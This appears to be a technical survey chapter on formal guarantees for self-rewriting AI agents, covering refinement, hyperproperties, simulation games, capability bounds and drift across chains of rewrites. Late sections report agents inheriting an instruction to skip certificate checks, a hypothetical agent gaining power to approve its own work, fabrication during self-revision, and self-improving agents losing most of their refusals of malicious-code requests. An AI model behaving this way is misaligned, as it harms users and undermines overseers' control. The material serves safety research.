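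Noninterference is 2-safety, since two finished runs with equal public inputs and different observations are enough to refute it. Other requirements need a larger k. Suppose a system splits a password into k shares, and anyone who has all the shares can reconstruct it. The requirement that the system never reveal all k shares, even across different runs, is k-safety, because each run might reveal just one share, and it would then take k runs to show a violation.

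Checking a k-safety property reduces to checking an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. This construction generalises the product programs used to compare two versions.

Generalised noninterference is not a k-safety property for any k. If we have seen Parity pay 50 on 51 and 0 on 52, the missing run might still occur the next time someone requests 51. Testing alone can therefore never refute generalised noninterference. A refutation has to show from the program text that the missing run is impossible.

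### What refinement preserves

A hyperproperty H is subset-closed if, whenever it allows a set of runs, it also allows every subset of that set. Trace refinement replaces a system whose set of runs is T with one whose set of runs is a subset T′ of T. If Old always finishes and we record only starting states and results, every refinement of Old in Back's sense is also a trace refinement.

**Theorem.** Trace refinement always preserves a hyperproperty H exactly when H is subset-closed.

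If H is subset-closed and allows T, then it also allows every subset T′ of T, so trace refinement preserves H. If H is not subset-closed, then it allows some set T but not some subset T′ of T, and replacing T with T′ is a trace refinement that does not preserve H.

All trace properties are subset-closed, and so is every k-safety hyperproperty. If a subset T′ of T contains k runs that show a violation, T contains them too. Refinement therefore preserves noninterference. However, Old does not satisfy noninterference on large requests, so refinement has no noninterference to preserve there. Old does satisfy generalised noninterference on those requests, but Parity shows that this property is not subset-closed.

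Refinement can also break a promise that the mean time over all runs is at most one second. If half of a system's runs take 0.5 seconds and the other half take 1.3, the mean is 0.9. A refinement that keeps only the slow runs raises the mean to 1.3.

### The refinement paradox

Computer scientists call the loss of secrecy under refinement the refinement paradox. Jeremy Jacob described it in the late 1980s. McLean's 1994 paper *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* gives an example in which the original system can do anything, so every public output is possible with every secret input. A refinement keeps only the runs in which each secret input reappears one step later as a public output. McLean credits McCullough with the earlier observation that refinement fails to preserve many secrecy requirements. He adds that removing a possible output can be enough to open a channel, so the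 problem isn't limited to the extra details an implementation introduces.

It is debatable whether refinement is to blame. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* quotes Bill Roscoe's remark that it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it is allowed to behave insecurely. The description of Old already allows it to choose its payments by parity. On this view, Old never protected the secret, and the owner should have required noninterference in the strict sense, which refinement preserves.

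Clarkson and Schneider give two reasons for tolerating choices that an observer can see. The choice may come from a scheduler that secrets cannot influence, or it may stand for probabilities that nobody knows. In either case the strict version would reject a safe system. But if the owner accepts the generalised version, someone has to check secrecy again after each rewrite, which refinement was meant to avoid. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, still describes refinement of secure information flow as an old and difficult task.

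### A stack that leaks a secret

Attiya and Enea (2019), in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, found the paradox in a published data structure. In a stack, "push" adds an item and "pop" removes the one added most recently. Each operation on an ideal stack is a single indivisible step, but a pop takes several steps in a stack designed by Afek and colleagues. It reads how far an array is filled, then searches backward from there until it finds an item. Any behavior observable in a program that uses this stack is also possible with the ideal one, so the real stack is a refinement of it.

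The example program has three threads, which are sequences of steps that take turns:

- The first pushes 0, then pops an item into the public variable low1.
- The second pushes 1, then pops an item into the public variable low2.
- The third waits for both of these pushes, pushes 2, and then reads a secret bit.

A scheduler decides whose turn it is and can take into account everything that has happened so far. With the real stack, it can proceed like this:

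1. Push 0, then push 1.
2. Start both pops, and pause each one after it has read how far the array is filled.
3. Run the third thread, which pushes 2 and reads the secret bit.
4. If the bit is 1, finish the first thread's pop first, so that it takes the 1. If the bit is 0, let the second thread take the 1, which leaves the 0 for the first.

Neither pop finds the 2, because each starts its search below it. At the end, low1 always equals the secret bit. No scheduler can achieve this with the ideal stack. To return 0 and 1, both pops would have to finish before the 2 is pushed, and at that point the program has not yet read the secret.

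Attiya and Enea propose a stronger kind of refinement, called strong refinement, to prevent such leaks. For every scheduler of a program that uses the new stack, some scheduler of the same program with the old stack must produce exactly the same set of observable runs. They count a hyperproperty as satisfied only if it holds under every scheduler. Strong refinement then preserves every hyperproperty, subset-closed or not, because the old stack could also produce every set of runs that the new stack can.

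They prove that strong refinement holds exactly when there is a forward simulation, a way to match each step of the new object with steps of the old one without knowing what comes later. A system of several independent objects satisfies strong refinement if each object does, so one can check them separately. The stack of Afek and colleagues does not strongly refine the ideal stack, but it does strongly refine a looser description that leaves the order of some items open. A proof of secrecy based on that description would also apply to the real stack.

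For the payment agent, the result depends on when Old makes its choice. If Old chooses after reading the request, some scheduler can make it behave like Parity. Old then fails generalised noninterference under that scheduler, consistent with Roscoe's remark. If Old chooses between 0 and 50 before reading the request, no scheduler can make the choice depend on r, so Parity is not a strong refinement. An owner who cares about secrecy must therefore specify what information may influence an open choice.

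Other code running alongside the agent, such as a plug-in, may be hostile. In *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018) ask which promises survive translation into another language when the program runs alongside arbitrary code in that language. They call this robust preservation. To preserve trace properties, every run that an attacker can cause in the new program must be one that some attacker could have caused in the old program, possibly a different one for each run. To preserve hyperproperties, a single attacker on the old program must account for all the runs together, so in practice the new program must hide its data from the other code as well as protect it from tampering.

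### Two versions as one system

So far the hyperproperties have described one program at a time. To compare two versions, we can combine them into one system that first picks a version and then runs it. Each run carries a label, old or new. The spending limit, in the form where each new run has an old match, becomes a hyperproperty of the combined system:

For every run t labelled new, there is a run u labelled old with the same request and stop flag, such that p(t) ≤ p(u).

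If every pair of runs must satisfy p′ ≤ p, the promise becomes a 2-safety hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider suggest a slightly different construction, in which each run of the combined system consists of a run of each program version side by side. Abate and colleagues define comparisons between programs directly and call them relational hyperproperties. One of their examples, that program A's output is less than program B's on every input, is almost the same as the spending limit.

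Labels also link secrecy with equivalence. Suppose the version label is secret and the request, stop flag and payment are public. Generalised noninterference of the combined system then requires that any request and payment that can occur together under one version can also occur together under the other. The two versions therefore have the same possible payments on every input, and no customer can tell which version is in service.

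The spending limit on the combined system is not subset-closed, because removing old runs can leave a new run without a match. Removing only new runs preserves the limit. Copy, the successor identical to Old, satisfies the limit relative to Old. But if somebody replaces the record of Old with Frugal, a refinement of Old, Copy violates the limit, because it can pay 50 on a request for 60 where Frugal can pay only 0. Anyone who wants to check the guarantee later therefore has to keep the exact predecessor.

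### HyperLTL

To have a computer check such promises, we need a formal language for them. *A temporal logic of security* (2013) introduced HyperLTL, which extends a standard logic for single runs called linear temporal logic. In that logic, G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some moment from now on". The formula G(request → F answer) thus says that an answer eventually follows every request. HyperLTL adds "for all runs" (∀π) and "there is a run" (∃π), and attaches the name of a run to each fact. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes the two secrecy requirements as follows, where h is the secret input, l the public input and o the output:

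- Determinism for the observer: ∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′)
- Generalised noninterference: ∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G((h_π ↔ h_π″) ∧ (l_π′ ↔ l_π″) ∧ (o_π′ ↔ o_π″))

The first formula corresponds to noninterference in the strict sense. Each letter stands for a fact that is true or false, so we have to write a payment in bits.

For a system with finitely many states, an algorithm can decide whether any HyperLTL formula holds. The cost depends mainly on how often the formula switches between "for all" and "there is":

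| Quantifiers | Example | Memory needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Only ∀ | Noninterference | Grows with the logarithm of the number of states |
| ∀, then ∃ | Generalised noninterference, the spending limit | Grows as a polynomial in the number of states |
| Each further switch | | Grows by another exponential |

Checking takes much less computation if the system never returns to an earlier state. But each extra bit of memory can double the number of states, so even the check in the second row can be infeasible for a realistic agent.

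An owner might also ask whether any system could satisfy a list of promises. Finkbeiner reports that no algorithm can answer this for all ∀∃ formulas. The tool EAHyper can check whether one promise implies another when each uses only one kind of quantifier.

Programs with unbounded numbers or memory need proofs instead of an exhaustive search. Cousot and Wang (2025), in *Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation*, point out that a proof method for arbitrary hyperproperties has to describe exactly what the program does. It therefore needs the strongest loop invariant, whereas an ordinary proof can use one that is true but incomplete. They derive simpler rules for restricted classes of hyperproperties, including the ∀∀ and ∀∃ forms.

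### Leaking nothing new

A relational postcondition compares one old run with one new run. To promise that a successor leaks nothing new, we have to compare what an observer could conclude from each version, and that depends on several runs at once.

Suppose the shop knows the stop flag is clear but knows nothing about the size of the request. The table gives the number of requests that could have led to each payment.

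| Program | After a payment of 0 | After a payment of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 51 | 51 |
| Steady | 1 | 51 |
| Frugal | 51 | 1 |
| Parity | 26 | 26 |
| Zero | 101 | never pays 50 |

Steady and Frugal hid the request when we considered only requests above 50. Over the whole range of requests, each has a payment that reveals it. If Steady pays 0, the customer must have asked for 0, whereas under Old the request could also have been anything above 50. Refining Old can reduce the numbers in such a table but not increase them, since it adds no runs.

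"Leaks nothing new" can then mean that every request that could have led to a payment under Old can still lead to it under New. On the combined system:

For every new run t and old run u with the same stop flag and payment, there is a new run w with that flag and payment and u's request.

A refinement of Old satisfies this condition only if it leaves both payments possible on every large unstopped request. Repaired does satisfy it. Because Repaired pays 0 whenever the flag is set, the shop can no longer recognise stopped requests above 90. The condition is not enough by itself, though. A successor that pays 1,000 + r would satisfy it, because no old run has the same payment, but it would reveal every request exactly. The owner should therefore also forbid any payment that Old could not have made on some request with the same flag.

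Both conditions cover only what the runs record. If the shop can also measure how long the agent takes, a successor with the same payments may reveal more. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) shows that when observers of a compiled program see finer detail, noninterference of the original program guarantees only a weaker form for the compiled one. The order of events can leak information too. *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Olderog, 2023) describes a system in which one value of the secret lets two public events happen independently, while the other value makes the system choose their order. The system satisfies generalised noninterference if we record each run as a simple sequence. But an attacker who insists on one order always succeeds with the first value and can get stuck with the second.

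### Treating like cases alike

Suppose that requests also carry the customer's name, which Old ignores. A successor that handles large unstopped requests by paying 50 to customers whose names begin with A to M, and 0 to everyone else, is a refinement of Old. To exclude it, the owner can require:

For all runs t and u of New, if the request and the stop flag are the same in both, then the payment is the same in both, even if the names differ.

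This is the formula for noninterference, with the name in place of the secret. It is a 2-safety property, so an auditor can show a violation by submitting the same request under two names, and later refinements cannot break it. Old fails because it leaves a choice open, but Steady passes. The owner can therefore ask the successor for more equal treatment than the predecessor gave.

A similar promise covers nearly identical cases. The owner could require that when the flag is clear, raising a request by 1 changes the payment by at most 1. Steady satisfies this, but Frugal does not, because it pays 50 on a request for 50 and nothing on a request for 51.

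Often nobody has listed which differences between customers should not matter. If both versions are deterministic, the owner can instead require New to give two inputs the same payment whenever Old does. A violation involves four runs, two of each version, so this is a 4-safety hyperproperty of the combined system. The requirement would keep New from starting to use a customer's name or the time of day if Old ignored them. It would also block some improvements. If Steady were the predecessor, New could never pay more on an unstopped request for 80 than on one for 60, because Steady paid 50 on both.

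## Keeping abilities without adding powers

A successor, New, is "no worse" than its predecessor, Old, only if it can still do what Old could do and does nothing Old was not permitted to do. Both conditions are needed, because a program that may do anything meets the first, and a program that does nothing meets the second.

### Matching steps in both directions

Simulation, which Robin Milner introduced in 1971, compares two systems step by step and can express either demand. Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations* (1998), describe it as a game between two players, here called the challenger and the defender. In each round, the challenger makes any step that one system allows, and the defender must answer with a step of the other system that looks the same from outside. The defender loses if no such step exists and wins if the game goes on forever. The defender's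 system simulates the challenger's if the defender can always win.

- No added powers: Old simulates New. Whatever New does, Old could have done at that point.
- No lost abilities: New simulates Old. Whatever Old could do, New can still do.

Here are four possible successors to the payment agent:

| Candidate | No added powers | No lost abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Copy: identical to Old | passes | passes |
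| Frugal: like Old, but always pays 0 on unstopped requests above 50 | passes | fails |
| Anything: may pay any amount on any request | fails | passes |
| Repaired: like Old, but always pays 0 when stop is set | fails | fails |

A successor that passes both tests has the same possible payments as Old on every input, so it keeps the stop defect. Repaired fails both tests only because it removes that defect, although the owner never permitted the payments on those ten inputs and would not miss them. Simulation uses Old's abilities to determine both what the program may do and what it should still be able to do, but on these inputs they are a poor guide to either.

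Simulation is stricter than a comparison of complete runs. Suppose Old acknowledges a large request and then chooses whether to pay 0 or 50. A successor called Early makes that choice when it acknowledges the request. Both programs have the same two runs, but Early does not simulate Old, because after the acknowledgement Early can pay only one amount and the challenger can let Old pay the other. The difference matters if anything after the acknowledgement, such as a late correction from the customer, is supposed to affect the payment.

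### Whose step it is

So far the game has not distinguished the customer's steps, such as requests, from the agent's, such as payments. This gives odd results. A successor that refuses all requests above 50 passes the test for added powers because it only leaves steps out, while one that accepts requests up to 500 fails because Old could not accept them. Alur and colleagues point out that, under the traditional notions, a component can count as a refinement by constraining its environment, for example by refusing inputs.

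Their paper also gives an example in which power moves from one component to another without changing the possible runs. Two processes share two variables, x and y, which both start as false and can change to true but not back. In the original version, one process controls x and the other controls y. In the variant, the process that controlled y sets both variables while both are false. The same sequences of values remain possible, so simulation holds in both directions. But the process that originally controlled only y can now make x true by itself. If x recorded a supervisor's approval and that process were an AI agent, the agent could now approve its own work, and a list of possible runs would not reveal the change.

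Alternating refinement takes account of who controls what. For the payment agent, each round of the game has four moves:

1. The challenger chooses how New will act, which means a payment for each request it might receive.
2. The defender chooses how Old would act.
3. The challenger chooses a request from among those that Old accepts.
4. The defender has to choose the same request for New, and the two payments have to match.

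If New refuses the request, the defender has no fourth move and New fails. The challenger has to pick a request that Old accepts, so a request that only New accepts never comes up. If the defender wins, Old could also have brought about anything that New can bring about regardless of what its environment does. The variant with the two variables therefore fails. For finite systems, a computer can find the winner in polynomial time.

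The result can depend on which components we count as the agent. Alur and colleagues prove that two components can each pass the check separately but be more powerful together than they were before. An owner who replaces the agent and one of its plug-ins in the same rewrite therefore has to check them together.

### Inputs, outputs and silence

The game requires knowledge of both systems' internal states, so someone who can only send requests to New may not be able to tell whether it passes. *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans, 2019) gives a version in which a tester can show from outside that New fails. The tester records inputs and outputs in order and may end the record with an input that the system refuses. New passes if every record it can produce is one that Old could have produced, or continues past an input that Old might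 have refused. So New must accept every input that Old was sure to accept, and on those inputs it must produce only outputs that Old might have produced.

New may respond in any way to a newly accepted input, as with refinement outside the old domain, but here it may also respond in any way to every later input in the run. Suppose Old refuses requests above 100 and New accepts them. Once a customer has asked for 101, New may pay a million on the next request for 10, and every record would still count as acceptable. A separate specification for the larger requests therefore has to cover everything that comes after them too.

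Alternating refinement for components with inputs and outputs also has a gap in preserving abilities. Lüttgen and Vogler (2013), in *Richer Interface Automata with Optimistic and Pessimistic Compatibility*, note that a component can meet any such requirement by accepting all inputs and never producing an output. One remedy, which Janssen and colleagues use, is to treat silence as something a tester can observe, so that New may stay silent only where Old might have.

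Lüttgen and Vogler's remedy is to mark some steps as required and others as merely allowed, an idea from the modal transition systems of Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen. Every required step is also allowed. New refines Old if

- New accepts every input that Old has to accept,
- New can produce every output that Old has to be able to produce, and
- Old is allowed every output that New may produce.

The same conditions must hold again after each matched step. New may do some internal work before a required output, but it must accept a required input at once, because this theory treats a message that arrives at an unready component as an error. Larsen, Nyman and Wąsowski (2007), in *Modal I/O Automata for Interface and Product Line Theories*, had shown that systems without these marks correspond to a special case of systems with them, and that alternating refinement and modal refinement coincide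 in that case.

The marks let the owner separate abilities from permissions. For the payment agent, they could look like this:

| Stop flag | Request | Has to be able to pay | Is allowed to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0 to 50 | r | r |
| clear | 51 to 100 | 50 | 0 or 50 |
| set | any | 0 | 0 |

Repaired now passes. Frugal fails because it can never pay 50 on an unstopped request for 60 and because it still pays out on the ten stopped requests. Old also fails on those ten. The first two rows come from selected parts of Old's behaviour, while the last row comes from the agent's specification, so the owner has had to edit the record that Old provides.

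An owner might also tolerate a few departures from Old without listing them in advance. *Interface simulation distances*, by Cerny, Chmelík and colleagues, lets the defender make errors in the alternating game and counts them, so the result is a distance between two systems instead of a pass or a fail. But a plain count would include the repair of the stop defect like any other departure.

### New operations and old expectations

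Rewrites often add operations as well as changing existing ones. Object-oriented programming has a similar problem, because a program written for one type of object may receive an object of a more specialised subtype. *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) requires that any property provable about objects of the original type also hold for objects of the subtype. Checking that the operations take and return the right kinds of data is not enough. A stack and a queue can both have operations that add and remove a number, but a stack returns the newest number and a queue returns the oldest, so a program that expects a stack will probably go wrong if it gets a queue.

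Applied to a self-rewrite, with Old as the original type and New as the subtype, their main rules are these:

- New does not strengthen preconditions. Where Old's precondition for an operation holds, New's does too.
- New does not weaken postconditions. New's postcondition for an operation implies Old's.
- New keeps history constraints. These are conditions on any earlier and later state of the same object, and New's have to imply Old's.

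If New stores its data differently, a function first translates New's states into Old's, much like the coupling relation in data refinement. New also must not signal errors that Old's users don't expect.

The rules for preconditions and postconditions cover only the operations that Old already had. The history constraint limits the ones that New adds. Liskov and Wing's examples are a bag of numbers whose maximum size never changes and a set that only grows. For the payment agent, an auditor might rely on the amount spent today never falling before midnight. Suppose that New keeps the payment operation unchanged but adds a reset operation that sets the day's total to 0. If anyone calls reset, the auditor sees the total fall and the agent can spend more than the daily limit of 1,000, even if every other user only requests payments. Liskov and Wing were studying databases in which several users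 share an object, and they wanted a user who knows only the old type to be able to rely on it whatever the other users do.

Somebody has to write the constraint down in advance. Liskov and Wing's alternative is to require that each new operation be explained as a sequence of old ones. For example, replacing the top item of a stack has the same effect as removing an item and then adding one. An operation that pays two requests at once would be acceptable if it had the same effect as two payments. No sequence of payments lowers the day's total, so reset fails. This seems the better rule for an owner who cannot list everything that people rely on, although it also blocks useful additions such as refunds.

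Both definitions compare specifications, not code. They permit a repair of the stop defect because the agent's specification never allowed those payments. But they don't protect abilities that the specification leaves out, so they accept Zero, which always pays 0, as relative correctness does. Liskov and Wing also don't cover promises that something will eventually happen, such as a promise that every customer will get an answer.

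### A bound on the tasks a successor can solve

For an agent that solves problems, we may care less about its individual steps than about which problems it can solve at all. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers an agent together with its permissions and a checker that accepts or rejects its solutions. The agent has some support by default, such as certain data or editing rights, and the interface may permit more. Support determines which records of work the agent may submit to the checker. Lu then defines two sets of tasks:

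- The native reach L contains each task for which the checker would accept some solution with a record available under default support.
- The closure frontier F contains each task for which the checker would accept some solution with a record available under any support the interface permits.

L is always part of F. Both sets concern whether an acceptable solution exists, not whether the agent is likely to find it. Lu also requires that the checker accept only correct solutions.

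**Theorem.** Let L′ be the successor's native reach. Then L′ ⊆ F if

- whenever the successor's checker would accept a task with some record, the predecessor's checker would accept that task with the same record, and
- every record available to the successor by default was available to the predecessor under some permitted support.

For the proof, take any task in L′. The successor has a default record with which its checker accepts some solution to the task. The predecessor could have obtained this record, and with it the predecessor's own checker would have accepted the task, so the task is in F.

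Lu calls the result elementary, but its contrapositive is useful. If a successor natively solves a task outside the old frontier, every record with which it does so breaks one of the two conditions. An owner who wants to prevent new powers can therefore focus on changes to the permissions and the checker, and let the agent rewrite its search freely. Lu also proves that moving a test from the permissions to the checker, or back, changes neither L nor F, so merely reorganising the code in this way can't count as a new capability.

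The theorem limits only what New gains. A successor whose checker rejects everything meets both conditions but solves nothing. To protect abilities as well, the owner should require L ⊆ L′ ⊆ F, so that New natively solves everything Old did and nothing that was out of Old's reach. Like relative correctness, this requirement still lets New solve an old task in a way that Old never could.

### Faster search and wider permissions

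Lu tested the distinction on a small program-repair problem. A program takes d true-or-false inputs, where d is 4 or 8, and combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value is left. Each of the d − 1 combining steps is AND, OR or XOR, and all of them start as AND. A task is a table of the correct output for every combination of inputs. The agent has to find operators that produce this table, but it does not see the table itself and may change only the operators it has permission to change. Lu used explicit search procedures, not a neural model.

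Blind search submits candidates in a fixed order until the checker accepts one. Guided search uses the same order, but whenever the checker rejects a candidate, it also returns an input that the candidate got wrong, along with the right answer. Guided search stores these examples and skips any later candidate that gets one of them wrong. It never skips a correct program, so both procedures end with the same program.

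Lu ran both on every reachable task in 16 different orders, which makes 36,864 paired runs:

| Inputs | Operators the agent may change | Reachable tasks | Mean checker calls, blind | Mean checker calls, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | the 2 that combine inputs directly | 9 | 5.00 | 2.94 |
| 4 | all 3 | 27 | 14.00 | 4.27 |
| 8 | the 4 that combine inputs directly | 81 | 41.00 | 5.56 |
| 8 | all 7 | 2,187 | 1,094.00 | 10.42 |

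With eight inputs and full permission, feedback cut the mean number of checker calls from 1,094 to 10.42 without changing which tasks could be solved. Wider permission, by contrast, raised the number of reachable tasks from 81 to 2,187 and made the average search longer. The drop in checker calls overstates the reduction in work, because guided search still examines the candidates it doesn't send to the checker.

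Wider permission provably lets the agent solve a task that no better search could solve without it. The task is to output true if the first half of the inputs are all true or the second half are all true. Suppose the first half are all true and the second half are all false, so the correct answer is true. AND, OR and XOR all return false when both of their inputs are false, so the second half of the tree returns false whatever operators the agent chooses there. The last operator is AND, so unless the agent has permission to change it, the program returns false.

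The agent may change only one operator by default, which gives it a native reach of 3 tasks. If a rewrite made the four operators in the third row of the table editable by default, native reach would rise to 81 tasks and the frontier would not change. That rewrite would satisfy the requirement L ⊆ L′ ⊆ F, but making all seven operators editable would violate it.

A successor could also meet the requirement and still lose most of its usefulness. Guided search never needed more than 35 checker calls per task in these runs. If a rewrite replaced it with blind search and the owner allowed 35 calls per task, the agent would go from solving all 2,187 tasks to solving 35, whatever order it searched in, while L and F stayed the same. Conversely, Lu notes that a higher score doesn't prove that the successor kept its old tasks or that it gained any outside the frontier.

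## Chains of rewrites

An agent that rewrites itself once will probably do so again. After 50 rewrites, the owner may have 50 proofs, each comparing a version with the one before it. Users, however, care how the current version compares with the one they started with. Let V₀ be the first version, V₁ its successor, and so on. We need to know when guarantees between consecutive versions together imply a guarantee between V₀ and the latest version.

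### Guarantees that carry over

Refinement is transitive: if every version refines its predecessor, the last version refines the first, however long the chain is. Relative correctness by a specification R is transitive too, because for deterministic programs it is an inclusion between competence domains:

dom(R ∩ V₀) ⊆ dom(R ∩ V₁) ⊆ dom(R ∩ V₂).

The definition for programs with open choices adds a condition on errors, which also holds across a chain of rewrites. On an input where V₀ could succeed, any error V₂ can make is one V₁ could have made, and therefore one V₀ could have made.

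All of this requires the specification to stay fixed. Let R be the payment agent's own specification, and let Service be a second specification that requires only that p = r on unstopped requests up to 50.

| Version | Inputs where R holds | Inputs where Service holds |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired: like Old, but always pays 0 when stop is set | 202 | 202 |
| Zero: always pays 0 | 202 | 152 |
| Lavish: pays a million, except that it pays 0 on an unstopped request for 0 | 1 | 152 |

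Zero is as correct as Repaired under R, and Lavish is as correct as Zero under Service. Both rewrites pass, but Lavish violates R on 201 of the 202 inputs.

Making the specification stricter can also break the chain. Suppose the owner adds a minimum payment of 50 on unstopped requests above 50. Frugal pays 0 on these requests, which satisfied the old specification but fails the new one, so its successor is allowed to pay a million on them. The owner can prevent this by keeping the old specification alongside the new one.

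The bound on the tasks a successor can solve, L ⊆ L′ ⊆ F, isn't transitive either, because each rewrite may change the frontier F. In Lu's repair problem with eight inputs, suppose the interface permits changes to four operators, so that F contains 81 tasks. One rewrite could extend the permission to all seven operators without changing the defaults, and the next could make all seven editable by default. Both rewrites satisfy the bound, but the agent now natively solves 2,187 tasks. To prevent this, the owner also has to require that the frontier never grow.

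### Versions that never finish

The relation p′ ≤ p is transitive for numbers, but the spending limit for all pairs of runs is not transitive for programs. In the chain Steady, Loop, Lavish, Loop never finishes, so it satisfies any relation to Steady, and Lavish satisfies any relation to Loop. Both rewrites therefore meet the limit, but Lavish pays far more than Steady, so the limit does not hold between those two.

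Suppose that, on the same input, a run of V₀ pays p and a run of V₂ pays p″. If V₁ has a terminating run on that input that pays p′, then p′ ≤ p and p″ ≤ p′, so p″ ≤ p. If V₁ has no terminating run on that input, nothing guarantees that p″ ≤ p. Relative termination is enough to rule out this case, since it guarantees that V₁ has a terminating run on every input where V₀ has one.

A program that always hangs cannot write a successor, but an agent whose payment routine hangs, perhaps on only a few inputs, may still have a working REWRITE. The chain then breaks on the inputs where the routine hangs.

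The spending limit that requires each new run to match an old one doesn't have this gap. Each run of V₂ matches a run of V₁, which matches a run of V₀. Loop can still enter the chain, but no version after it can ever pay anything, which keeps the money safe but makes the agent useless.

### Small permitted losses

The owner of an agent built around a language model often has only a success rate from a test. Two tests of the same version rarely give the same rate, so the owner has to tolerate some apparent loss. Suppose V₀ succeeds on 90% of its tasks. The table gives the lowest success rate that each of two tolerances permits.

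| Rewrites | Loss of 0.5 percentage points each time | Loss of 0.5% of the current level each time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| 50 | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| 100 | 40.0% | 54.5% |
| 180 | 0% | 36.5% |

A fixed tolerance of 0.5 points per rewrite permits a total loss of up to 25 points after 50 rewrites. A proportional tolerance of 0.5% can leave as little as 0.995⁵⁰, or 77.8%, of the starting level. Losses this large can accumulate even if all 50 comparisons are correct and each successor is at most slightly worse than its predecessor.

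These are worst cases, and in practice gains may offset losses. But if the agent is also under pressure to become faster or cheaper to run, it may use the whole allowance in every rewrite.

The owner could instead set a total budget, for example by permitting a loss of 2.5 points on the first rewrite and half the previous allowance on each later one. The total then stays below 5 points forever, but the allowances soon become too small to measure. At a success rate of about 90%, a difference of half a point equals two standard errors only if each version attempts about 29,000 tasks. (Guarantees about expected performance have their own section.)

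### Biocreep in drug trials

Medicine has the same problem. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. A treatment that passes may become the standard for the next trial, and after several trials doctors might accept one that is useless or harmful. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) call this process bio-creep in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*.

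*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates how losses can accumulate with a hypothetical chain of four treatments, which are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. Each trial compares a treatment only with the one before. The nominal risk of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment is 2.5% per trial, but the actual risk can rise to between 8% and 10% if a tenth of the patients switch to the other group's treatment, because switching makes the groups more alike. Similarly, two versions of an agent could look alike if both hand difficult tasks to the same backup program.

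The evidence that biocreep has actually happened is less clear. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, took the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times. If 69% of the treatments entering such trials are worse than the standard, as they assumed, then a treatment that passed the median trial had a 56% chance of being worse, so the margins filtered out rather few bad treatments. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, looked at the results of registered trials and unexpectedly found that the new treatments were better on average. They concluded that a decline was "not imminent, at least on average".

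In simulations by Everson-Stewart and Emerson, biocreep was rare unless the effect of the standard treatment changed from one trial to the next. This exception seems likely to matter for AI agents, because their tasks change. If an owner compares the successor's score today with the predecessor's score from last year, the predecessor may no longer be able to achieve that old score. It is safer to run both versions on the same current tasks.

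### Comparing with an anchor version

*A victim of its own progress*, an article about trials of migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original trials against placebo. The owner of a self-rewriting agent can similarly compare every later successor with an anchor, a fixed earlier version. If the anchor succeeds on 90% of tasks and the owner tolerates a loss of 5 points, no accepted version can be below 85%, whether it comes after 50 rewrites or 5,000. By the same standard as before, the test also needs only about 290 tasks per version to detect a loss of 5 points, instead of 29,000.

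But an anchor also has drawbacks. The owner has to keep it working, along with its tools and its language model, which the provider may withdraw. Proofs also get harder as later versions differ more from V₀. If the guarantee is exact and transitive, it is therefore better to compare each version with the one before it, and the comparison with V₀ follows.

An anchor also doesn't protect later gains. With a tolerance of 5 points, if the anchor scores 70% and its distant successor 90%, the next version may fall to 65%. To keep the gains, the owner has to compare each version with both its predecessor and the anchor, or move the anchor forward. But each move allows another 5-point drop, so with a new anchor every ten rewrites, the agent may again lose 25 points in 50 rewrites. It is safer to move the anchor only to a version that is clearly better than the old anchor.

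Anchors also help find inherited faults. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some training tasks used self-signed security certificates. In response, the agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Comparing two neighbouring versions that both have the instruction would show no loss. Comparing a version with an anchor from before the contamination could reveal the fault, if someone tests how the agent handles certificates.

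### Experiments on drift

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measure change against the initial model instead of the preceding one, so that noise between cycles does not obscure a long-term trend. They had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, revise its answers to 189 tasks over up to 20 cycles. Their drift index combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical distribution of the answers. A run stopped if the index exceeded 0.44, a threshold they set after a small calibration study.

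| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Mean drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

Truthfulness had the smallest gain and the most drift. The model broke the explicit rules for truthfulness 170 times, mostly by making things up, and broke none of those for code and mathematics.

This is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because there was no run without them for comparison. The cycles changed the prompt, not the model's weights. The paper also gives the share of tasks that settled down as both 27.5% and 91.5%. The index measures difference rather than harm, so doubling the length of an answer gives the highest possible score for that feature even if the longer answer is better.

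Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured harm more directly. They tested how often agents refused requests for malicious code before and after letting them improve themselves at ordinary work.

| What the agent changed | Process | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its memory | 3 rounds of summarising its experience with programming tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% |
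| Its workflow | 20 rounds of optimisation on programming tasks | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which could be the most dangerous one when the request was malicious. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

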